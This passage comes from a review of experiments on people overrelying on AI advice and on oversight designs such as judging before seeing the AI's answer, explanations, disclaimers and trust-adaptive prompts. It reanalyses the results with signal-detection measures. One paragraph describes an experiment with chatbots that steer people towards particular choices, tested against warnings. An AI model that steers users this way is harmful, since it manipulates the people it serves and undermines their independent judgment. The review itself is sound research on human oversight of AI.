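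When a dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. When the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, the final answer was wrong in 82 of 569 cases, or 14%. In some of those 82 cases, the dermatologist may only have become less confident, because any rating near the middle of the slider counted as wrong.

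Overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%. A dermatologist who had copied every AI answer would have scored 79%. In 1,245 cases, dermatologists kept a wrong answer when the AI had the right one, about 15 times as often as they abandoned a right answer after wrong advice. Underreliance was by far the larger problem for this group, but they had given their own answers before seeing the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change.

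Some overreliance on AI may be deference to advice in general. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated this general deference from deference to AI in an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work with five answers, already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved 8 in half of the scenarios and 2 in the others, so the proposed grade was three points too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed grade to a human colleague or an algorithm and asked the teachers for their own grade.

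When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a colleague. Their final grades were on average 1.58 points from the fair grade when they thought an algorithm had proposed the grade, and 1.38 points when they thought a colleague had. With statistical controls, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague figure. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the supposed source made no significant difference.

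Even then, most of the remaining error also occurred when the proposed mark was labeled as coming from a human. Sánchez cites a similar result from an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or a human expert. Goulas and colleagues had no group that graded without a proposed mark, so some of the gap between the teachers' grades and the fair grade may reflect the teachers' own grading standards.

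The paper attributes over half of the extra deference to teachers' beliefs about the algorithm's ability and responsibility. This explanation is uncertain because the teachers gave those ratings after grading and, on average, rated the algorithm less favourably than the colleague.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. The dermatologists' results can support three very different rates:

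| What counts as overreliance | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong final answer after wrong advice | 625 of 1,115 | 56% |
| A right first answer lost after wrong advice | 82 of 569 | 14% |
| A right first answer lost, as a share of all cases | 82 of 5,352 | 1.5% |

In 543 of the 625 cases, the dermatologist had been wrong before seeing the AI's answer, so the 56% is less comparable than it looks to the 65% of wrong directives that Skitka's students followed in the flight simulator. The pathologists' 7% is a share of all cases, so the comparable figure for the dermatologists is 1.5%. The pathologists changed right answers to wrong ones more often, though their AI also made more errors.

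The choice of outcome can matter as much as the formula. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) gave trainee radiologists wrong AI risk estimates for breast images and scored both the BI-RADS category and the recommended care. In 19.4% of the cases where trainees chose the right category, they still changed the patient's care to follow the AI's error. They chose the wrong category but the right care in only 4.3% of cases. Scoring only the categories would have missed much of the harm.

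The measured harm from wrong AI advice also depends on the comparison. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreting X-ray images became 4.8 points less accurate after wrong AI feedback and 13.4 points more accurate after correct feedback, compared with their own first answers. If the two sets of images were equally hard, comparing accuracy after wrong feedback with accuracy after correct feedback would have shown a gap of about 18 points, nearly four times the 4.8-point loss. The mammogram experiment and the trial with physicians in Pakistan both used that kind of comparison.

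People may rely more on AI when its answers are hard to check, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of difficulty. Consistent with this idea, the participants who did worst were those asked about film details, which they couldn't check without the film, whereas the teachers could work out the fair grade from the marked answers. But the students in Skitka's simulator followed most wrong directives despite having accurate gauges, and the dermatologists relied little on the AI in a task where they were often wrong alone.

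The share of wrong advice ranged from about 20% for the dermatologists to nearly 100% for the film questions. A higher share gives people more chances to make a mistake, so it inflates any overreliance rate calculated over all cases. It could also lower the rate per wrong recommendation, if people notice the errors and become more careful.

Clinicians can continue to accept wrong AI recommendations even when they get feedback on each one. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 recommendations each, 11 of them wrong. After every decision, the participants learned whether the recommendation had been right. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5% of the right ones.

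Pooling everyone's decisions gives a discrimination (d′) of about 0.97 and a criterion (c) of −0.49, so people could partly tell right advice from wrong but leaned towards accepting it. With the same discrimination, they would have scored best by leaning slightly towards rejection, because both kinds of mistake lost them ten points and the AI was wrong slightly more often than right. The researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections, so the true rate of acceptance may have been somewhat higher.

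Correct early recommendations may have made these participants too trusting, and later errors may have been slow to undo that trust. The first four recommendations in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment were right, as were the first ten in the mammogram experiment. Küper and colleagues instead mixed right and wrong advice in a random order, and found much less reliance. However, none of these experiments compared correct early recommendations with incorrect ones.

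Experienced clinicians usually overrely on AI somewhat less. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes flagged an aneurysm that was not there. On those scans, inexperienced readers reported no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers reported none in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. In the radiography experiment, students lost 9.6 points after wrong feedback, twice the average loss. Professional experience was also linked to lower reliance among the pathologists and the dermatologists. However, dermatologists with more than five years' experience gained about as little from the AI as their junior colleagues.

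Familiarity with technology may instead increase overreliance. Among the Greek teachers, those who were younger, highly educated and confident with technology deferred most to the algorithm's harsh grades.

Invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Researchers who plant errors can control how many there are and which cases they affect, but people might not meet similar errors in practice. Rosbach and colleagues used a real detector that was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Their screen also marked the cells the AI had detected, so a pathologist could see whether it had mistaken healthy cells for tumour. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw only a category the researchers had made up. This difference may explain part of the gap between the two results, although the tasks and definitions differ too.

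### Change over repeated use

A single average can hide changes in overreliance during an experiment. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that long series of tasks made people complacent. They asked 47 participants to read 50 short biographies and choose the occupation of the person described from five options, with an AI's prediction shown above the text. They divided the biographies into ten blocks of five, with one wrong prediction in each block, and shuffled the blocks. This let them measure overreliance at ten points in the series.

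Among people who did all the tasks in one session, fitted overreliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while their time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Overall agreement with the AI rose by about 11 points over the series, so people were probably accepting more right predictions as well as more wrong ones. In signal-detection terms, their criterion seems to have moved towards acceptance, with little sign of change in their ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

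Other participants did one block at a time, with at least an hour between blocks. These participants overrelied more on average, although Zhang and colleagues expected the breaks to reduce overreliance. Their overreliance increased over time if the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, and decreased slightly if it did not. Each condition had only about a dozen people, so this difference is weak evidence. Participants also complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may not have made the work less tiresome.

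The increase could come from boredom, or from growing trust in an AI that was right four times out of five. Boredom would make long experiments overstate overreliance in jobs where people consult an AI only occasionally. If trust is the cause, short experiments would understate it in jobs where people use the same system every day. Choudhury and colleagues found that trust fell slightly over their 21 cases, but their participants used a much worse AI and learned of each error immediately.

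## Experiments that make people judge before they see the AI's answer

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is the oversight design that researchers have tested most. It is a kind of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes someone think before accepting a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" interrupt doctors who might otherwise settle on the first diagnosis that comes to mind.

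*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) sets out two competing predictions about what a first answer does. The protective account is that a first answer gives people something to check the AI against. If the ZeroEyes analysts in Oviedo had written down what the boy was holding before they saw an alert, some might have written "clarinet", and the alert would have conflicted with a judgment they had reasons for. The competing account is that people anchor on their first answer and defend it whether or not the AI is right, so an analyst who mistook a rifle for a clarinet would dismiss a correct alert.

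If people use their first answer as a standard for checking the AI's, they should accept fewer wrong recommendations and about as many right ones, so their discrimination (d′) should rise. If answering first mainly commits them to their own answer, they should accept fewer of both, and the main change should be in their criterion (c). Both effects could occur together.

People judge advice partly by whether it agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgments. Some of this is reasonable, since someone who is usually right has grounds to doubt a system that contradicts them. But the German dermatologists seem to have doubted the AI much more than was reasonable, since they rarely changed a wrong first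 answer even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

### Requests, first answers and enforced waits

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI recommendations. They suspected that people rarely examine each suggestion and instead form a general view of whether the AI is worth following. In their experiment, 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each, along with a low-carbohydrate replacement that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both. It identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and suggested replacing a different one in the rest.

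Three of the designs forced people to think:

- With advice on request, the suggestion stayed hidden until the person clicked a button.
- With judgment first, the person chose both ingredients, then saw the suggestion and could revise.
- With an enforced wait, a message stated for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion appeared.

Two simpler displays showed the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. Another condition had no AI. Each participant used two of the designs, chosen at random, and saw three wrong suggestions in each.

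When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time with the simple displays and 48% with the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple displays, 27% with forcing and 49% without AI. Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. On a stricter measure, which required agreement with the AI on both the ingredient and its replacement, overreliance was 30% with the simple displays and 26% with forcing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

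Across all the meals, people identified the right ingredient 56% of the time with the simple displays and 57% with the forcing designs. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but by only about one point overall. Since three-quarters of the suggestions were right, this implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points on those. Both groups did better than people without AI (42%) and worse than the AI alone (75%).

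Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, so their experiment supports the designs as a group but gives little evidence about having people judge before they see the AI's answer. Researchers have since extended the idea to plans proposed by AI agents and to partial explanations, which reduced overreliance in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*.

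Participants mildly disliked the forcing designs and rated them as more complex than the simple displays (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and willingness to use the system were also slightly lower, but not significantly. Participants who trusted and liked a design less tended to do better when its suggestions were wrong. Buçinca and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between a design's acceptability and its effectiveness. The correlation could also arise because sceptical people both like an AI less and check it more.

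The researchers also split participants in half by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They concluded that forcing mostly helped the high scorers, and later work such as *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* repeats that conclusion. The evidence for it is thin. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right ingredients from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers, nearly the same gain. A gap appeared only on the stricter measure, where high scorers went from 2% to 11% and low scorers from 3% to about 6%. The researchers tested each half separately, and a significant result in only one half does not show that the two halves differ.

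### Two trials with opposite results

Yan randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to judge before seeing the AI's recommendation, to see the recommendation first, or to work without AI. Each trainee read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as right only if both the plan and the reason matched the choice of a panel of seven experts. Six of the AI's recommendations agreed with the panel and six contained a deliberate error. In one scenario with an error, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The AI's recommendation treated this silence as disengagement and suggested calling on students at random, but the panel considered silence alone to be weak evidence.

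After misleading advice, the judgment-first group got 53.5% of the scenarios right, compared with 37.3% for the recommendation-first group (odds ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.59). The judgment-first group copied the misleading plan and reason in full 26% of the time, compared with 47% for the recommendation-first group. Trainees without AI did better than the recommendation-first group and about as well as the judgment-first group, so judging first seems to have removed most of the harm from the misleading advice.

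After good advice, the judgment-first group got 65.2% right and the recommendation-first group 66.2%. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.82 (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.13), which was not statistically significant. But Yan did not design the trial to show that the two procedures were equally good. At the lower end of the interval, judging first would reduce accuracy after good advice by about 12 points.

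Half of the recommendations in the trial were misleading, but most AI systems in use are wrong much less often, so even a small loss of accuracy on good advice could matter a great deal in practice. Based on the raw percentages, judging first would improve overall accuracy if the AI was wrong more than about 6% of the time. The adjusted odds ratio implies a larger loss on good advice, of four or five percentage points, which raises the break-even error rate to about 22%. Both thresholds assume that people would respond to each recommendation in the same way if errors were rarer.

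Some trainees in the judgment-first group probably revised their answers because they thought again, rather than because they followed the AI. After misleading advice, 10.3% of answers changed from right to wrong, and after good advice, 19.5% changed from wrong to right. For each scenario, Yan gave roughly half the trainees good advice and the rest misleading advice, so first answers should have been about equally accurate in both cases. These changes alone would therefore have made final accuracy about 30 points higher after good advice, but the actual gap was 12 points. Many trainees must also have corrected wrong answers after misleading advice or changed right answers to wrong ones after good advice.

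Yan showed everyone the scenarios in the same order, so the effects of practice or tiredness cannot be separated from differences between scenarios. The fixed order applied to both groups and is unlikely to have produced the gap between them. Yan also did not preregister the analysis or conceal the allocation of trainees to groups. The recommendation-first group received an extra prompt to reread the scenario and reconsider, which should have narrowed the gap if it had any effect.

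In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found no such protection. Their 48 participants, all physicians or final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests. To simulate a system that breaks down in use, they then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Half the participants saw the AI's classification before they listened. The other half listened and classified each sound on their own, then saw the AI's classification and gave a final answer.

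Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging first gave no overall benefit. In the last block, people who judged first scored 52% and people who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. Because there were two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, the two groups accepted 48% and 35% of its recommendations, respectively. The unaided first answers did not become measurably less accurate over the experiment, so people who judged first had a sound basis for checking the AI but often abandoned it.

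The gap in the last block is uncertain because each group had 24 people and scores varied widely. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, and stronger evidence that it did not greatly help these participants. In the last block, the researchers also paired each heart sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. All participants completed the blocks in the same order, so the trial can't show how much of the result came from the AI's errors, the mismatched displays or fatigue.

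Only three people in each group (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had deteriorated. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 42% of those who saw the AI's answer first had noticed a decline, compared with 33% of those who judged first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect such failures, because they can track a system's results across many patients. A judgment-first design could help, because a hospital could log physicians' first answers and raise an alarm when they disagree with the AI far more often than before. Disagreement would rise in this way if physicians' own accuracy stayed steady while the AI went from 90% right to always wrong.

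Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible criteria for successful oversight. People and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or they should at least do no worse than people alone. In the first block, participants scored 81% and the AI scored 90%, so they did not beat it. In the later blocks, they beat the failing AI but did worse than the unaided first answers. The more accurate an AI is, the harder it is to beat, so a claim that oversight worked means little unless it specifies the criterion and the AI's accuracy. In Yan's trial, when the advice was misleading, people who judged first did no worse than unaided people, while those who saw the recommendation first did worse.

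### Advice only on request or after a disagreement

Judging first adds work to every case, so some designs show the AI's answer only when it seems likely to matter. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments that tested such designs. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs. The researchers warned participants that the model could be wrong but did not say how often.

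In one experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and had to request it for the rest, which they did 27% of the time. They followed advice more often when they had asked for it, probably because they asked when they were unsure. Overall accuracy barely differed. With advice on request, people did slightly worse when the AI was right and perhaps slightly better when it was wrong, though the second difference was not significant. This is roughly what would happen if the design just made people use the AI less.

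In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer on whether two faces matched, and could request its similarity score. They requested the score for 13% of the pairs. This time, people who requested it were less likely to follow the AI, whether or not the AI was right. They seem to have requested it when they already doubted the AI's answer, and seeing the score did not change their minds.

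The remaining experiment, with 86 people, came closest to a judgment-first design. Participants gave their own answer to a face-matching task, saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed, and could then switch. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they switched 59% of the time (relative AI reliance, or RAIR). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 84% of the time (relative self-reliance, or RSR). People judging hotel reviews in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues scored lower on both measures, so the face-matching participants were fairly good at deciding when to switch.

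When the AI was wrong about a pair, participants' final answers still matched its answer 38% of the time, compared with 28% when they saw its answer alongside the photographs from the start. In 26% of these cases, the participant had made the same mistake as the AI, so they were shown no disagreement and had no chance to revise. Participants knew they would see the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs, so they could infer that it agreed when no message appeared.

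Kokje and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they count overreliance only where advice appeared on the screen. By that count, it fell from 2.1% of all decisions to 0.9%. This is a fair measure of how people responded to wrong advice, but an organisation choosing a design would also care about the mistakes that people and the AI shared. The researchers say their designs in general reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. In this experiment, though, people rejected the AI's right answers less often when they judged first, in 4.0% of all decisions against 5.6%. Their accuracy when judging first was 93.2%, slightly above the AI's own and not significantly different from the 92.3% when they saw its answer immediately. Each block of 40 pairs contained only three AI errors, so the figures for wrong advice are imprecise.

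Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing procedures on psychiatric decisions, with 373 people who assessed the risk of violence. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the procedures reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. This fits the pattern Buçinca and colleagues reported, but it doesn't establish that forcing has no effect.

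Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran an experiment on chatbots that steer people towards particular choices. Participants without any protection followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, they followed the steering 63.0% of the time, which did not differ significantly from either of the other rates. With 150 people in five groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of the written response, but its results don't support the idea that requiring more effort always gives more protection.

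### Why the results disagree

This table gives a rough comparison of the published averages from the four experiments that report enough detail. In each cell, the first figure is for people who saw the AI's answer immediately and the second is for people who used the forcing design. "Accepted" means the final answer agreed with the AI's.

| | Wrong AI answers accepted | Right AI answers accepted | Discrimination, d′ |
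|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, three forcing designs combined | 64% → 48% | 72% → 67% | 0.2 → 0.5 |
| Yan, judgment first | 47% → 26% | 66% → 65% | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| Kokje and colleagues, advice after disagreement | 28% → 38% | 94% → 96% | 2.1 → 2.0 |
| Schlicker and colleagues, judgment first, last block | 35% → 48% | AI never right | – |

In the experiments by Yan and by Buçinca and colleagues, discrimination between good and bad advice rose, as expected under the protective account. Part of the rise may only reflect people's own skill, since people who rely more on a fairly good first answer will score higher even if they are no better at evaluating advice. None of the four experiments shows the pattern expected from commitment alone, in which people accept much less of the AI's advice, whether good or bad.

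Chance is unlikely to explain all of the conflict between Yan's results and those of Schlicker and colleagues. After misleading advice, Yan's confidence interval corresponds to a benefit of about 8 to 23 points from judging first, while the interval for the last block of heart sounds allows a benefit of at most about 2 points. Differences in the people, the tasks or the AI probably contributed.

**Confidence in one's own skill.** The physicians and students who judged first had become less confident in their unaided answers by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Their trust in the AI did not fall measurably until the fourth block. They may have taken each disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were wrong. Yan's trainees were overconfident on average, which could have helped them resist bad advice. This explanation is conjecture, because neither trial manipulated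 confidence, and Schlicker and colleagues describe their analysis of confidence as exploratory.

**The accuracy people expect from the AI.** The claim of 96% accuracy gave the physicians a good reason to defer, at least at first. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching study of theirs that supports part of this explanation. They told people different accuracy rates for the same AI, and people followed it more when the stated rate was high. None of these experiments tested whether a high stated accuracy also cancels the benefit of judging first. The dermatologists judged first and barely used their AI, even though they had heard it was 80% accurate.

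Yan's participants never learned which answers were right, and the procedure that Schlicker and colleagues describe includes no feedback either, so a lack of feedback cannot explain why the two trials differ. It might explain why so few physicians noticed the AI's decline, but the clinicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues overrelied on the AI despite getting feedback on every case.

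Yan's trainees got roughly half of the scenarios right without AI, so judging first can help even when people often make mistakes alone. Whether people can say why they chose an answer may matter more than how difficult the task is. The trainees had to select a reason along with a plan, and could compare that reason with the evidence in the text. A physician who thinks a heartbeat sounds normal can replay the recording but has less evidence to cite when the AI labels it abnormal. This explanation is conjecture, but a trial could test it by asking only half of the people who judge first to give a reason.

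The AI was right on nine of the first ten heart sounds, whereas Yan's trainees received good and misleading advice equally often. This early accuracy may have led the physicians to trust the AI, as may also have happened in the mammogram experiment. If so, judging first would help least when a trusted system begins to fail, but this is untested because the blocks came in a fixed order.

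## Experiments on explanations, uncertainty cues and the effort of correcting

Oversight designs can change when people see the AI's answer (as judgment-first designs do), what they see alongside it (such as an explanation or a confidence score), or how much work it takes to disagree.

Explanations once seemed likely to reduce overreliance, because bad reasons might reveal a wrong answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) mentions a medical model whose explanations made experts suspicious by showing that it treated a history of asthma as lowering the risk of dying from pneumonia. Many experiments also found that people decided better with an AI that gave explanations than they did alone, but these gains do not show that explanations helped anyone find the AI's mistakes. In the eight earlier experiments that the paper lists, the AI was more accurate by itself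 than with the person, so people could have improved simply by agreeing with it more often. In one of them, people told genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with the AI, which scored 87% by itself.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered questions from the law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or argued briefly for an LSAT answer. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the LSAT part of the study.

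On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its answer. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, they made people more willing to accept the AI's answers in general, so people were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved performance by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less because most of its mistakes on book reviews were obvious.

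Explanations may have had little to add to the confidence scores. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 answers in which it had the least confidence. Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting evidence for both possible answers on those 25 reviews. People then agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. Explanations written by a person did no better than the AI's. When the researchers analysed comments from people who had seen explanations, 42% mentioned using them, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning.

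Lane and colleagues also found in their experiment that evaluators deferred more to an AI when it gave a narrative rationale for its recommendation. This added deference is a problem only when the recommendation is wrong.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

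In a maze experiment, participants had to find which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw a highlighted line from the start to the suggested exit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall.

Suppose a small maze takes five seconds to solve and the line takes just as long to check. The line saves no effort, so it should not change what people do. Now suppose a large maze takes two minutes to solve, but its line takes 15 seconds to check. Without the line, many people will trust the AI rather than spend two minutes solving the maze. The line lets them catch an error in 15 seconds.

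Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 people in total, reusing some groups from one study to the next:

- **Harder mazes.** The first study had 340 participants. The line reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference at 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. The researchers had expected a reduction on the middle size too.
- **Harder explanations.** Another 170 people read the AI's route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right". They overrelied more than people who saw the line, and about as much as people with no explanation.
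- **Easier explanations.** For 31 new participants, the line either stopped or changed colour where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw the colour change accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 people were in that group.
- **Higher pay.** In a study of 114 people, a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze led to less overreliance than a bonus of one cent.
- **The value of an explanation.** The last 76 people chose between 100 credits for a maze without an explanation and fewer credits for one with it. They gave up about 17 more credits for the line on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for the line than for written directions.

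The line also raised accuracy on the largest mazes. The AI was right on four mazes out of five, so people who had only become more suspicious of it would probably have become less accurate. The line therefore seems to have improved their discrimination (d′).

However, a line through a maze that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is correct. Few explanations offer such proof. Highlighted words in a beer review, for example, show what influenced the AI but not whether its answer is correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations, which real systems do not provide.

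They suggest that explanations failed in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues because the reviews were too easy to judge without help and the LSAT arguments were too hard to check. This is plausible, but they inferred the effort after seeing the results. A stronger test would be to measure how long people take to do each task alone and to check each explanation, and then predict where explanations will help.

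*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested whether people think harder when an explanation is incomplete. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The AI's suggestion came with no explanation, a partial one or a full one. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. The cost-benefit account would predict this if full explanations made the suggestions easier to check. People high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations. These results concern wrong suggestions, so they do not show whether people also rejected more of the right ones.

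### Warnings and obstacles on chatbot advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of error with advice from the language model GPT-4o. Their 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw the advice and answered again. One group saw ordinary advice, and the other three saw one of these changes:

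- a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information
- red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability
- an argument or calculation that supported an answer without stating it.

The LSAT advice was right about half the time. The table covers cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Its last two columns, discrimination (d′) and criterion (c), are calculated from the published rates.

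| LSAT advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| With answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Highlighting and unstated answers both significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. People also followed correct advice less often, although neither decrease was significant by itself. Both designs make advice harder to use or less convincing, whether or not it is correct.

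This is clearer in the jar task. Bo and colleagues counted advice as helpful if it was closer to the true number than the person's first estimate was. With ordinary advice, people moved more than halfway towards it 80% of the time when it was helpful and 61% when it was not. When they had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, both figures were 45%, so they followed less bad advice but were no more likely to follow good advice than bad.

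Highlighting may have failed because it did not identify the errors. A word's probability measures how predictable the word was to the model, not how likely the whole answer is to be right. The researchers had also deliberately produced wrong advice for the experiment. Participants who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than the control group did. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, however, people could use the confidence scores to find the AI's errors, because the scores were low for nearly all of them.

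The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved Bo and colleagues' measure of appropriate reliance, which is the share of right advice that people followed, divided by the share of wrong advice they followed. This evidence is fragile because the result was barely significant (p = 0.04), the researchers did not correct for testing several measures, and the improvement did not recur with the jars. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive in Skitka's flight simulator had not helped either. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

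Everyone in this experiment, including the control group, answered before seeing the advice, so the results show only what these changes add when people already answer first.

### Intervening when trust is very high or low

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) matched the intervention to the person's current trust in the AI. A warning on every answer cannot suit both a person who trusts the AI too much and one who trusts it too little. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, gave a final answer and learned which was right. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

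In cases where doctors had first chosen a different answer from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

After a rating above 8, the AI's next recommendation came with a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. In other versions, a rating below 5 led to an explanation supporting the recommendation. Srinivasan and Thomason added the overreliance and underreliance rates together as a measure of total inappropriate reliance. Written with the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F) of signal detection theory:

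total inappropriate reliance = F + (1 − H) = 1 − (H − F)

This total falls only when the gap between people's acceptance of right and wrong recommendations widens. If people reject five percentage points more of both, the total stays the same. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced it by 19% to 36% across three settings, so people were not just becoming more suspicious of all recommendations.

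The researchers then gave 60 people advice from a real language model on science questions. Half of them also received both kinds of explanation, matched to their trust. At moments of very high or low trust, the gap between H and F was 16.5 percentage points without the explanations and 31.8 points with them. Final accuracy was 58.4% without the explanations and 67.8% with them.

These comparisons are weaker than they look, because an intervention can change people's trust. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, but people who later reported high trust in one group may have differed from those who reported it in another. The groups were also small, with 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each.

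Timing also seems to matter. Showing counter-explanations on every problem helped less than showing them only when trust was high, and in one setting it did worse than showing none. A forced ten-second pause after the recommendation reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not reduce underreliance. Buçinca and colleagues made people wait regardless of how much they trusted the AI, which may be one reason their forcing designs reduced accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right.

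Using this method at work would require knowing how much each person trusts the AI at that moment. The best of five attempts to estimate trust from people's earlier interactions correlated at only 0.51 with their own trust ratings. People in the experiment also learned the right answer after every problem, which rarely happens so quickly outside a laboratory.

### Evidence without a recommendation

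With explanations and pauses, people are still reacting to the AI's answer. Tim Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes this criticism of cognitive forcing, which helps people understand the AI's decision but gives them little information about the other options. Miller proposes a hypothesis-driven design instead, which makes no recommendation and lets people explore the evidence for different interpretations.

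*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared the two approaches with 290 people. Participants saw 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a particular theme was present. Some worked without AI and some used a hypothesis-driven design. The others saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. The simulated AI was 70% accurate.

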